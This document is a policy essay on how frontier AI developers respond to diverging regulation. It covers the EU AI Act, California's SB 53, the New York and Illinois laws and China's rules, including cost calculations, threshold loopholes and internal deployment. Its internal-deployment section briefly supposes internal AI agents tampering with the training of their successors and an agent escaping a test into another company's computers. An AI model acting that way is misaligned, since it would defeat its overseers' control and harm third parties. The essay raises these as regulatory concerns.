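As long as governments have no shared red lines, a developer faces different rules in each market and can decide separately in each whether to comply, withdraw, or move the regulated work to a place with lighter rules. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes this choice as a game in which companies and governments keep reacting to each other.

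### Moves and countermoves

The simplest version of the game has one government, which treats the rest of the world as fixed. It first regulates conduct on its own territory, where it already has courts, police and staff. A company then adapts its product, leaves the market, or moves the regulated activity abroad while still supplying customers in the country it left. Lancieri and colleagues call this last response evasion, though it is often legal. The government can tolerate evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad.

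Moving worked for Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence. European copyright law is territorial, so it arguably did not apply to the scanning, and Europeans could still use the service. Microsoft's storage of emails in European data centres protected them from the FBI only temporarily. A court ruled that the company did not have to hand them over, but Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to provide data under a warrant wherever they store it.

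The game can end in four ways for the regulating country. The government may decide not to regulate, because it sees little harm or expects enforcement to cost too much. If it does regulate, companies may comply, some may comply while others escape through gaps the government can't close, or companies may withdraw. Lancieri and colleagues think that moving to escape a rule is fairly rare, partly because companies expect the government to extend the rule to cover them after they move. The EU did this in advance by applying the AI Act to providers anywhere in the world that put models on the European market.

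When there are several governments, companies can also reward a country for keeping its rules light. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and the jobs they brought gave it a reason to go further, while other EU countries bore some of the harm. Governments also start trying to get ahead of one another.

The result depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling the same product everywhere. If the differences are small and separate versions are cheap, countries keep their own rules, as they do for consumer protection. If separate rules become expensive for everybody, governments may harmonise them, as they partly did for reviewing international mergers. A company may also choose to apply the strictest rule worldwide. Apple did this when it put USB-C ports on all its new iPhones after the EU required them. If governments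 insist on incompatible rules whatever the cost, the market fragments, which is why Google and Meta left China.

For AI, Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments increasingly treat the technology as a matter of national security. They expect some harmonisation between the United States and Europe, partly to isolate China. In a shorter account of the game, they describe President Trump's January 2025 order withdrawing Biden-era safety measures as a possible invitation for companies to move to America. Few frontier developers could have moved, since most of the leading ones were already American. The order is better evidence of governments competing to please the industry than of companies relocating.

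### The choice as an inequality

The game identifies a developer's options but not which one it will choose. That depends on costs, which a simple inequality can compare. Avoiding a rule pays when

C > L + M + P

where C is the cost of complying, L is the profit the developer would lose, M is the cost of moving or reorganising, and P is the expected penalty, meaning the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. All four must cover the same period. C includes only the extra cost of the rule, so a developer that already tests its models thoroughly for California has less to save by avoiding similar duties in Europe.

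The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The 7% that critics of the AI Act often quote is the maximum for banned uses of AI, such as social scoring. California can fine only large developers, up to $1 million per violation depending on its seriousness, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

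The table applies the European maximum to two imaginary developers whose models both carry systemic risk under the AI Act. Every other figure is invented.

| Per year | Large American lab | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €40 billion | €50 million |
| Sales in the EU | €8 billion | €4 million |
| Profit on those sales (L, if it withdraws) | €3.2 billion | €1.5 million |
| Cost of blocking European users (M) | €10 million | €0.1 million |
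| Total cost of withdrawing | €3.21 billion | €1.6 million |
| Cost of complying (C) | €100 million | €3 million |
| Maximum EU fine | €1.2 billion | €15 million |
| Cheapest lawful choice | Comply | Withdraw |

Compliance costs would have to be 32 times higher before leaving Europe made sense for the large lab. The small developer saves €1.4 million a year by leaving, although its compliance bill is a small fraction of the lab's. Much of the cost of testing a model and documenting the results does not depend on how many customers the model has, so the burden is greatest for companies with few customers. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) makes the same point about mid-sized firms, which must either limit where they operate or accept legal risks that large companies can pay lawyers to manage.

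The lab could also ignore the AI Act and keep selling. It would save €100 million but risk a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, which pays only if the chance of that fine is below about 8%. If the Commission also took the model off the market for half a year, the lab would lose another €1.6 billion in profit, and the break-even chance would fall below 4%. For the small developer, 3% of turnover is only €1.5 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. Leaving would be cheaper than ignoring the Act unless the chance of the maximum fine was below about 11%. Actual fines would probably be smaller, since the Commission has to keep them proportionate.

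California's fine changes the calculation very little. Suppose the lab would spend $5 million a year on complying with SB 53. If it expected the state to penalise one violation a year, it could save at least $4 million by ignoring the law. Fear of the fine therefore does little to explain why large developers comply. They have better reasons, such as their reputation and the risk that open defiance would lead to a stricter law. They also have almost no financial reason to leave the state. The penalties in the vetoed SB 1047 would have been harder to ignore. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that they went up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $50 million and $150 million for a model that cost $500 million to train.

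Compliance costs are much less certain than the fines. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, or as much as 17% of development costs. These estimates are a poor guide to frontier models, because the cost of writing a safety framework does not grow in proportion to the cost of the chips. Meta's work on another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, may be a better comparison. It took 590,000 engineering hours, according to ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, or about €90 million at an assumed €150 an hour.

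The inequality also leaves out delay, which is often cheaper than withdrawal. If a new model would add €300 million a year to the lab's European profit, launching it there two months late costs about €50 million. The delay gives the lab time to see how the AI Office interprets a duty, and it puts pressure on European politicians. A developer may hold back a product even when complying would be cheaper in the short term, because it hopes to get the rule changed.

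### Why moving rarely helps

Moving abroad helps a developer only if the rule depends on where it does the work. Google could avoid European copyright law by scanning elsewhere because the law applied only to scanning done in Europe. It kept its European users and broke no European law, so L and P were both close to zero and the only obstacle was the cost of moving.

The AI Act's duties for frontier models depend on whether a developer serves the European market. If the large lab spent €50 million moving its European researchers and servers to another continent but kept selling to Europeans, it would still owe all the same duties. If it then ignored them, it would be in the same legal position as a lab that had stayed and broken the law, but it would also have spent €50 million on the move. The only reliable way to avoid the duties is to give up European customers, and with them the value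 of the market.

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) attributes the difference to mobility. Capital can move, so heavy taxes on financial trades may drive the trading elsewhere. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so companies must meet the standards set by the consumers' government or lose those sales.

Copyright may be an exception within the AI Act. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues point out that it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. Developers therefore have some incentive to train elsewhere. How easily they could do so depends on data centres, chips and electricity as well as law.

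A developer can also stay where it is and change how the law classifies its work. Yew and colleagues examine conduct that follows the letter of the AI Act, defeats its purpose and saves money. A company might, for example, present a commercial project as scientific research, which the Act exempts. They compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption in the international whaling rules, under which it killed about 330 whales a year. In such cases M may be little more than legal fees. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of this kind in 2025, when much of the Act had yet to take effect, and relied mainly on examples from other industries.

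### The conditions for a Brussels effect

A developer that stays in Europe must also decide whether to follow European rules only there or everywhere. If it follows them everywhere, the EU's rules affect users in other countries without any change in those countries' laws. Bradford gives five conditions for this Brussels effect, and frontier models meet some of them more fully than others.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that the EU had at least 15% of the world's AI market, and perhaps about 20%. That is enough to keep large American developers interested. The share of each company's sales made in the EU matters too. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recycling cars, which affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers that sold many cars in Europe but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost none there.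 A Chinese developer that earns its money at home is in much the same position as the American carmakers.

The European Commission's AI Office has strong enforcement powers but perhaps too few staff. Because the Commission supervises frontier models itself, a developer cannot choose a lenient national regulator by choosing where to put its office. By contrast, national regulators enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles their cases, and a civil liberties group found that 98% of the major cases referred to it remained unresolved.

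Europe is stricter than the American states on testing, but California requires developers to publish more of their safety frameworks, and Illinois will require audits. Bradford notes that a company subject to several such laws may end up meeting the strictest parts of each, and so do more than any one government requires.

Ordinary users easily meet the condition that a rule's targets cannot move. Business customers meet it less well, because a multinational company could run some of its AI work from an office outside Europe.

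Companies apply one standard worldwide when separate versions would cost too much, and of the conditions for doing so, this one varies most among frontier models. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish changes made early in development, which require two separate products, from late changes that a company can switch on for one region. Tesla made a late change when it reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

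The same distinction applies to AI models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a version that complies with European rules would earn a developer €80 million less in the rest of the world. If compliance means changing the training data, training a second model might cost €500 million, so the developer would sell the European version everywhere. If compliance means adding a filter that costs €2 million a year to run separately, the developer would use the filter only in Europe.

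Securing the weights is the hardest duty in the Code of Practice to confine to one region. A thief needs only one copy, so strong security in Frankfurt does little good if the same weights sit on a poorly protected server in Texas. Tests for dangerous abilities also carry over, because a result obtained for the European launch applies to the same weights in America. But a developer could in principle launch in America first and finish the full European assessment afterwards, which would lose much of the benefit of testing before release. Filters, user verification and the decision to withhold a model are easy to apply by region, because a developer can check a customer's internet address or billing details.

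Siegmann and Anderljung expected a Brussels effect for some general-purpose models, while Lancieri and colleagues expect none for AI. The disagreement narrows if we look at individual duties. European rules are likely to improve security and testing for users everywhere, but they can't be relied on to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model outside Europe. Even cheap protections spread only partially. After the GDPR took effect, 58% of popular websites offered Americans its rights to delete their data and transfer it elsewhere.

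### Competitiveness and China

Companies and officials often argue more broadly that strict rules drive AI development to laxer places and help China win. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI told the American government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The App Association, in *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, predicts that capital and talent will leave for "more innovation-friendly jurisdictions" if America copies Europe's approach to regulating technology.

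The figures behind this argument show that European regulation is expensive, but not that it moves frontier development. Besides Meta's engineering hours, ITIF, a Washington think tank, points out that American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines but supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information technology services. The hours and the fines both concern privacy and competition laws. ITIF also cites a RAND finding that Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The AI Act's duties for frontier models did not yet apply then, and the largest gains were in developing countries, where European law had little effect on them.

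FII Institute (2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply with rules. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns products and not just paperwork. But the firms were describing a burden they want reduced, and the AI Act is not law in the UK. Delayed launches in Europe also do not show that any developer moved a laboratory.

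Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that the argument leads each country to drop its safeguards for fear of the others, leaving all of them less safe. The case for deregulating assumes that a country can keep the lead it gains, but Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A short lead gives both sides some support, because it suggests that weakening safety rules brings little lasting advantage, but also that even a brief delay could use up much of the lead. Weighing these points requires knowing how long frontier safety duties actually delay a model, and neither ITIF nor Abiri gives a figure.

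Abiri also argues that good regulation can help innovation. Much of the research on this concerns environmental law, where reviews have found that effects on competitiveness are generally small. Bradford notes that businesses have not moved to countries with lax pollution rules in the large numbers that critics feared. These findings cast doubt on predictions of mass relocation, although software companies can move more easily than chemical plants.

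ITIF's claim that Chinese competitors face "no comparable burden at home" is weak. Völkerrechtsblog describes Chinese duties on content moderation and labelling that apply before anyone has complained of harm, and warns that officials have wide discretion in enforcing them. Chinese companies must spend time and money on these duties and on compulsory tests before launch, while their American rivals do not. These requirements cover very little on weapons or loss of control, however, so ITIF's claim is fairer if it refers only to the burden of managing extreme dangers.

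The critics have good evidence that the threat of losing to China changes laws. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies cited the innovation race to press Newsom into vetoing SB 1047. Supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation also warned that America would lose to China without it. But the race to deregulate has limits. Three states have still passed frontier AI laws, and the EU has kept its duties for the most capable models.

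Threats to leave are also weaker evidence than they sound. OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. OpenAI stayed, and two years later it signed the Code of Practice.

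## Compute, revenue and public-service triggers and the gaps between them

A developer can sometimes avoid a rule without moving or leaving a market, because its model or company does not meet the rule's trigger. Europe's strictest duties depend on what a model can do, which is usually inferred from training compute. The American states combine compute with revenue, and China's main rules depend on who can use the service.

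### The legal wording

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model carries systemic risk under the AI Act if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities, which applies above 10²⁵ operations.

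The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting either test or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. If it can't substantiate the argument, the Commission rejects it and the strict duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The duties apply only to models placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

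The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply above a much lower threshold, which European Commission guidelines set at 10²³ operations for models that generate language, images or video.

The guidelines also offer two ways to estimate compute. The hardware method uses the chips and how long they ran. The architecture method, for a standard language model, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵. The research group Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

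California's SB 53, as archived in AGORA, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times higher than Europe's, and because it is part of the definition, a developer cannot argue that a model above it should be exempt. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute, well before release. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must write a safety framework. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

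New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds an exemption for academic research at the state's accredited universities, and requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and renew it every two years. Illinois requires a similar statement, renewed every year. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state. California's SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so a court might have to decide how far it reaches beyond California.

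China's Interim Measures apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API that other companies build on, regardless of the model's compute or the company's revenue. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. A small model with a large public audience can therefore face more scrutiny than a far more capable one that only a few laboratories use.

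### Four invented developers

Suppose that four developers release models next year: an American lab, a start-up, a distiller and a Chinese lab. The first three work in California and sell in Europe but not in China. The distiller trained a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, and its model now performs as well as frontier models. The Chinese lab runs a chat service in China and lets anyone, including Europeans, download its model's weights.

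| Developer | Training compute | Yearly revenue | EU | California | China's public-service rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American lab | 5 × 10²⁶ | $30 billion | Systemic-risk duties | All duties, including a safety framework | None |
| Chinese lab | 3 × 10²⁵ | $80 million | Systemic-risk duties | None | Assessment, filing and labels for the chat service |
| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 million | Systemic-risk duties | Basic report, incident reports, no misleading statements | None |
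| Distiller | 2 × 10²⁴ | $15 million | Basic duties, and systemic-risk duties if the model's abilities come to light | None | None |

New York and Illinois would treat the four much as California does once their duties start.

The Chinese lab faces its heaviest duties on catastrophic risk in Europe, even though it may earn almost nothing there. The AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. In China, the lab falls under the rules because it runs a chat service, since publishing the weights probably does not count as offering a service.

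The start-up has trained a model of the size that concerned California's legislators, but the state doesn't require the company to have a safety framework. California can't fine it either, because the penalties apply only to large developers. If the start-up's revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, it would count as a large developer from January 2028.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered this start-up. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 139 million chip-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, which would cost roughly $280 million at $2 an hour. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, which exempted companies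 like this one from the heavier duties before those duties took effect.

Legislators used a revenue test to spare small companies and, as compute gets cheaper, to keep the heavier duties from spreading to everyone who can afford 10²⁶ operations. But California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

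A developer that distills its model is the hardest case. In Europe, a model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities by definition, so the strict duties apply however little compute it used. But the distilled model uses too little compute to be presumed to have those capabilities, so if the developer did not report it, the AI Office would have to notice the model and test it.

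### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ operations. Another 22 probably used fewer, but Epoch cannot rule out that they reached that level. Its estimates exceed 10²⁶ for only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). Four of the 33 are Chinese, from ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai, and would be subject to Europe's presumption but not California's law.

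The list stops at models from mid-2025, so it must be well short of today's total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above Europe's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

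These figures depend heavily on guesswork, because many developers don't disclose their compute. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no number for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where it lacks training details, it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

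A regulator without access to company records would have the same trouble. In Europe, the AI Office can demand those records, but elsewhere outsiders mostly have to trust developers to determine whether a law applies to them.

### Staying just under a threshold

A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by a tenth, to 9.9 × 10²⁵, and keep the model outside SB 53. The model would probably lose little capability, since models improve gradually with compute.

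At the frontier, though, this tactic would work only briefly. In Epoch AI's central projection, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a leading developer would go from Europe's threshold to California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 18 months, and one that stayed below it would soon fall behind. The tactic suits a company with large revenue that trains well behind the frontier, because it avoids the full set of duties and gives up little.

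Disputes about how to count compute create more room for arbitrage. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count compute used to generate artificial training data, repeat work after a run crashes, or run experiments that fail to improve the model. The European guidelines count the compute used to generate artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, while SB 53 doesn't mention it. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate the data, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the European method, but the developer could argue in California that it never reached 10²⁶.

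Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such ambiguities give companies an incentive to keep models just under a threshold. They also expect states with similarly worded laws to count differently, so that one state's law covers a model that a neighbouring state's does not.

Europe has the better defence against developers who keep training just below the compute threshold, because the Commission can still designate a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, and the first of its yearly reviews is due by 1 January 2027.

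Deliberate use of these gaps would be difficult to prove because, to an outsider, a model that a company kept small to avoid the law looks like one it could not afford to train for longer. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act in 2025, but few developers publish the numbers needed to detect this kind of avoidance.

### Splitting the work

Europe, like California, counts fine-tuning toward its compute threshold, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages, though it might by splitting the training between two companies.

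Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a second continues training from its weights with another 6 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds 10²⁶, so the resulting model is a frontier model under California's SB 53. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model, so neither company qualifies. The affiliate rule doesn't close this gap because it combines affiliates' revenue, not their compute.

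New York and Illinois address this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert", so two companies working to a common plan could count as one developer. California's definitions lack that phrase. Lawyers who call the three statutes harmonised are right about most duties, but this difference would matter a good deal to a company planning such an arrangement.

Splitting revenue is harder because all three states add together the revenue of companies under common control, so a large company cannot avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. However, a large technology company could pay for a start-up's training in return for a noncontrolling 30% stake, and only the start-up's own revenue would normally count. New York and Illinois require ownership statements that would reveal such an investor, but only from developers that already count as large.

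Under Europe's rules, revenue doesn't affect which models are classified as carrying systemic risk, so rearranging ownership doesn't change the classification. However, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. Removing the safeguards from a downloadable model takes far less compute than this, so a modifier could make the model much more dangerous without taking on a provider's duties.

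Developers can also split a system into several models. Five specialised models that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations each add up to 1.5 × 10²⁶, yet none counts as a frontier model under California law. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that powerful AI products already combine several models with other software. There are good engineering reasons for this, including lower running costs, which a developer accused of avoidance could easily cite.

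### Inference compute and distillation

A model's abilities also depend on inference compute, the operations it performs while answering. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 4 × 10¹⁴. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses another 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, 50 times as many as for the answer itself. This may make the answer far better without changing the training compute.

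OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Both thresholds count the computation used for this training but not the computation used for reasoning when the model answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the smaller o1-mini would have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A large lab's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so even a company subject to all of California's duties can sell a powerful small model that its framework doesn't cover.

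Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the AI Act's reference to "cumulative" training compute would have to be read very broadly to cover such gains. He takes reports of disappointing results from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as a sign that bigger runs might be losing their value, though he notes that others disagree. Whether or not he is right, better training methods make compute a weaker measure of ability, because a developer using them can reach the same ability below the threshold.

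Companies turned to reasoning models because the method worked, not to avoid the thresholds, neither of which carried any duties in 2024. A developer today could still choose the method partly for legal reasons, but reasoning at length raises the cost of every answer, which adds up for a company with many customers.

Distillation is a bigger gap, because the smaller model can take little compute to run as well as to train. The European guidelines partly close it. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports that when regulators test whether a distilled model is general-purpose, its compute count includes the operations used to train the original. If the same count applied to the 10²⁵ presumption, a model distilled from one that met the presumption would meet it too. Even then, a company that distilled a rival's model by sending it millions of questions might not know how much compute the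 rival had used.

SB 53 has no rule on distillation. A court could treat the student model as a modified version of the teacher, but the developer would have the better argument that the two are separate, because the student is usually a separate model with its own weights.

New York's original RAISE Act had such a rule, which Hunton describes as covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. It would not have covered the hypothetical distiller, which spent about $2.8 million at the prices used above and was far below the $100 million needed to count as a large developer. The rule was aimed at large labs that sell a small copy of a model in place of the original. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version, without this rule, adopted California's scope.

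Distillation is common, and developers often do it openly. DeepSeek, for example, published several small models distilled from its R1 model in January 2025. Demand for models that are cheaper to run is enough to explain the practice, without assuming that developers want to avoid regulation.

### Serving only foreign customers

China's public-service trigger is the easiest to avoid. A Beijing company that offered a chatbot only to users abroad would not need to file it under the Interim Measures, although other Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity would still apply. Companies often make separate products for foreign markets for ordinary commercial reasons, so an export-only app is weak evidence of avoidance. The Measures let regulators arrange to block a foreign service that reaches people in China without following the rules, but they have no similar provision for a domestic company whose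 customers are all overseas.

The AI Act has the same gap in principle. A lab in Paris that sold its model only in Asia would not be placing it on the EU market. But it would have to keep the model from European customers, which would be a large sacrifice for most companies.

A lab cannot avoid New York's rules by serving only customers abroad, because developing its model in the state is enough for the rules to apply. California also requires a large developer to have a safety framework for its frontier models, wherever its customers are. Research and internal use are a separate problem, because some rules exempt them or cover them only partly.

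### Other possible triggers

The simplest fix is to raise the compute threshold as training runs grow. A law could cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, which would let regulators concentrate on the frontier. On Epoch AI's central projection, about 11 notable models would meet that test in 2030, while the total above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 235. But a moving threshold makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law will apply, and someone has to know how much compute the largest run used. It would also stop covering older models that had not become any safer.

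Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the developer, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or compute. The law would then cover all the company's activities, including its small models and systems built from several parts, and nobody would have to decide what belonged to which training run. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. The law would probably cover the start-up, which spent $280 million on a single run. It would not cover the distiller, and whether it covered the Chinese lab would depend on the spending threshold legislators set.

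Spending is a better trigger than revenue because a company can build a dangerous model before it has anything to sell. But a developer could hide its costs in a partner's accounts, much as it could divide training between companies, so the statute would need an "acting in concert" rule like New York's. The law might also cover large companies that spend heavily on harmless AI unless it defined frontier work carefully.

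A trigger based on tested capability is the only one here that reliably covers the distiller. It measures the danger more directly, and a developer can't avoid it by changing how it trains. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that specialists still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Much of the purpose of regulation is to learn about such abilities before they cause harm, so a law that applied only after a positive test would start too late. A developer might also avoid running the test that would bring it under the law.

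Caputo suggests watching other inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms. Inference compute is at least measurable, because inference runs on chips that someone owns or rents. Algorithms would be much harder to monitor, because companies guard them closely and a researcher can memorize one and take it to a new employer.

The best arrangement probably combines a compute threshold that developers can check before training with a power to designate models that fall below it. Europe already has both. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models than any American state law, and the power to designate is part of the reason. The three states could add this power without lowering the 10²⁶ threshold for everybody else, but they would need staff able to find and test a model like the distiller's. California would also have to change its revenue test, because a designated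 developer earning $15 million a year would still not need a safety framework.

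## Risky work done before or without public release

Some rules apply only once a model reaches customers, but a developer can benefit from the model, and create risks with it, well before then. Using a model this way is called internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. It differs from training because the model is already doing useful work. It may last for months before a release or for the model's whole life.

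### Why release is a poor marker of danger

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, says that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and gives several later examples. It also cites a May 2026 report in which METR found that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

The version that staff use can also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A misbehaving public chatbot usually gives a bad answer, but an internal agent could tamper with the training of its successor. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because the customers, researchers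 and journalists who find faults in released models never see the internal version.

Risk management has traditionally focused on the decision to release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, so an assessment timed for release may come after months of use.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

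The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, which combine a model with tools and other software. The Act covers a system once a provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", but covers a general-purpose model only once the provider places it on the EU market. The Act's definition of such models, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Read literally, these provisions exclude a model that nobody outside the company can use.

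Recital 97 complicates this reading. A recital explains a law and can guide a court, but it cannot override the law's articles. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, which arguably cancels the exemption for the most capable models.

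Pistillo thinks the most persuasive reason to cover internal use is the rule about building a model into a system. A model needs access to code, chips and tools to do AI research, so its developer has to build it into a system. If staff in the EU use that system, the developer has put it into service there, and the model counts as placed on the market too. Under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

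Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model used internally counts as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. One objection is that "placing on the market" does not naturally describe giving a tool to one's own staff. Pistillo concedes this, and also that stretching the phrase would leave little difference between marketing a system and putting it into service. In another commentary that Pistillo cites, Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt find it difficult to assess when research and testing fall under the Act. They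 also call the duties for models a "light" version of those for systems, which suggests that legislators may have intended the narrower coverage.

Even the broad reading has geographic limits. If a San Francisco lab lets only its American staff use a new model to write research code, it has not supplied the model for use in the EU, so the Act probably does not apply yet. The case for coverage becomes much stronger if the lab gives its Dublin office access. If the model also runs the safety filter on the lab's European chatbot, it is essential to a service for others, and the Commission's guidelines would cover it wherever the engineers work.

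### The research exemptions

A developer could also argue that its internal work is research. The Act exempts models and systems that a provider has "specifically developed" and deployed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The words "specifically" and "sole" make this exemption narrow. A model trained to do general office work does not qualify just because researchers also use it. On Pistillo's reading, neither does a model whose research improves the company's products.

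The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a chemical a year, and as product-oriented when it develops a product or improves production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception, but not a model that finds ways to train its successor more cheaply.

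The analogy has weaknesses. The Large Hadron Collider is clearly scientific but also large, and the EU's data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development. A developer could cite that definition to claim a much wider exemption.

A separate exemption in the Act covers research, testing and development *on* a model before the provider markets it or puts it into service. It protects ordinary training and evaluation, but not testing in real-world conditions. If an agent escapes during a test and enters another company's computers, a regulator could argue that the exemption no longer applies. The developer would reply that it never meant to test the agent in the real world.

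### What each regulator learns

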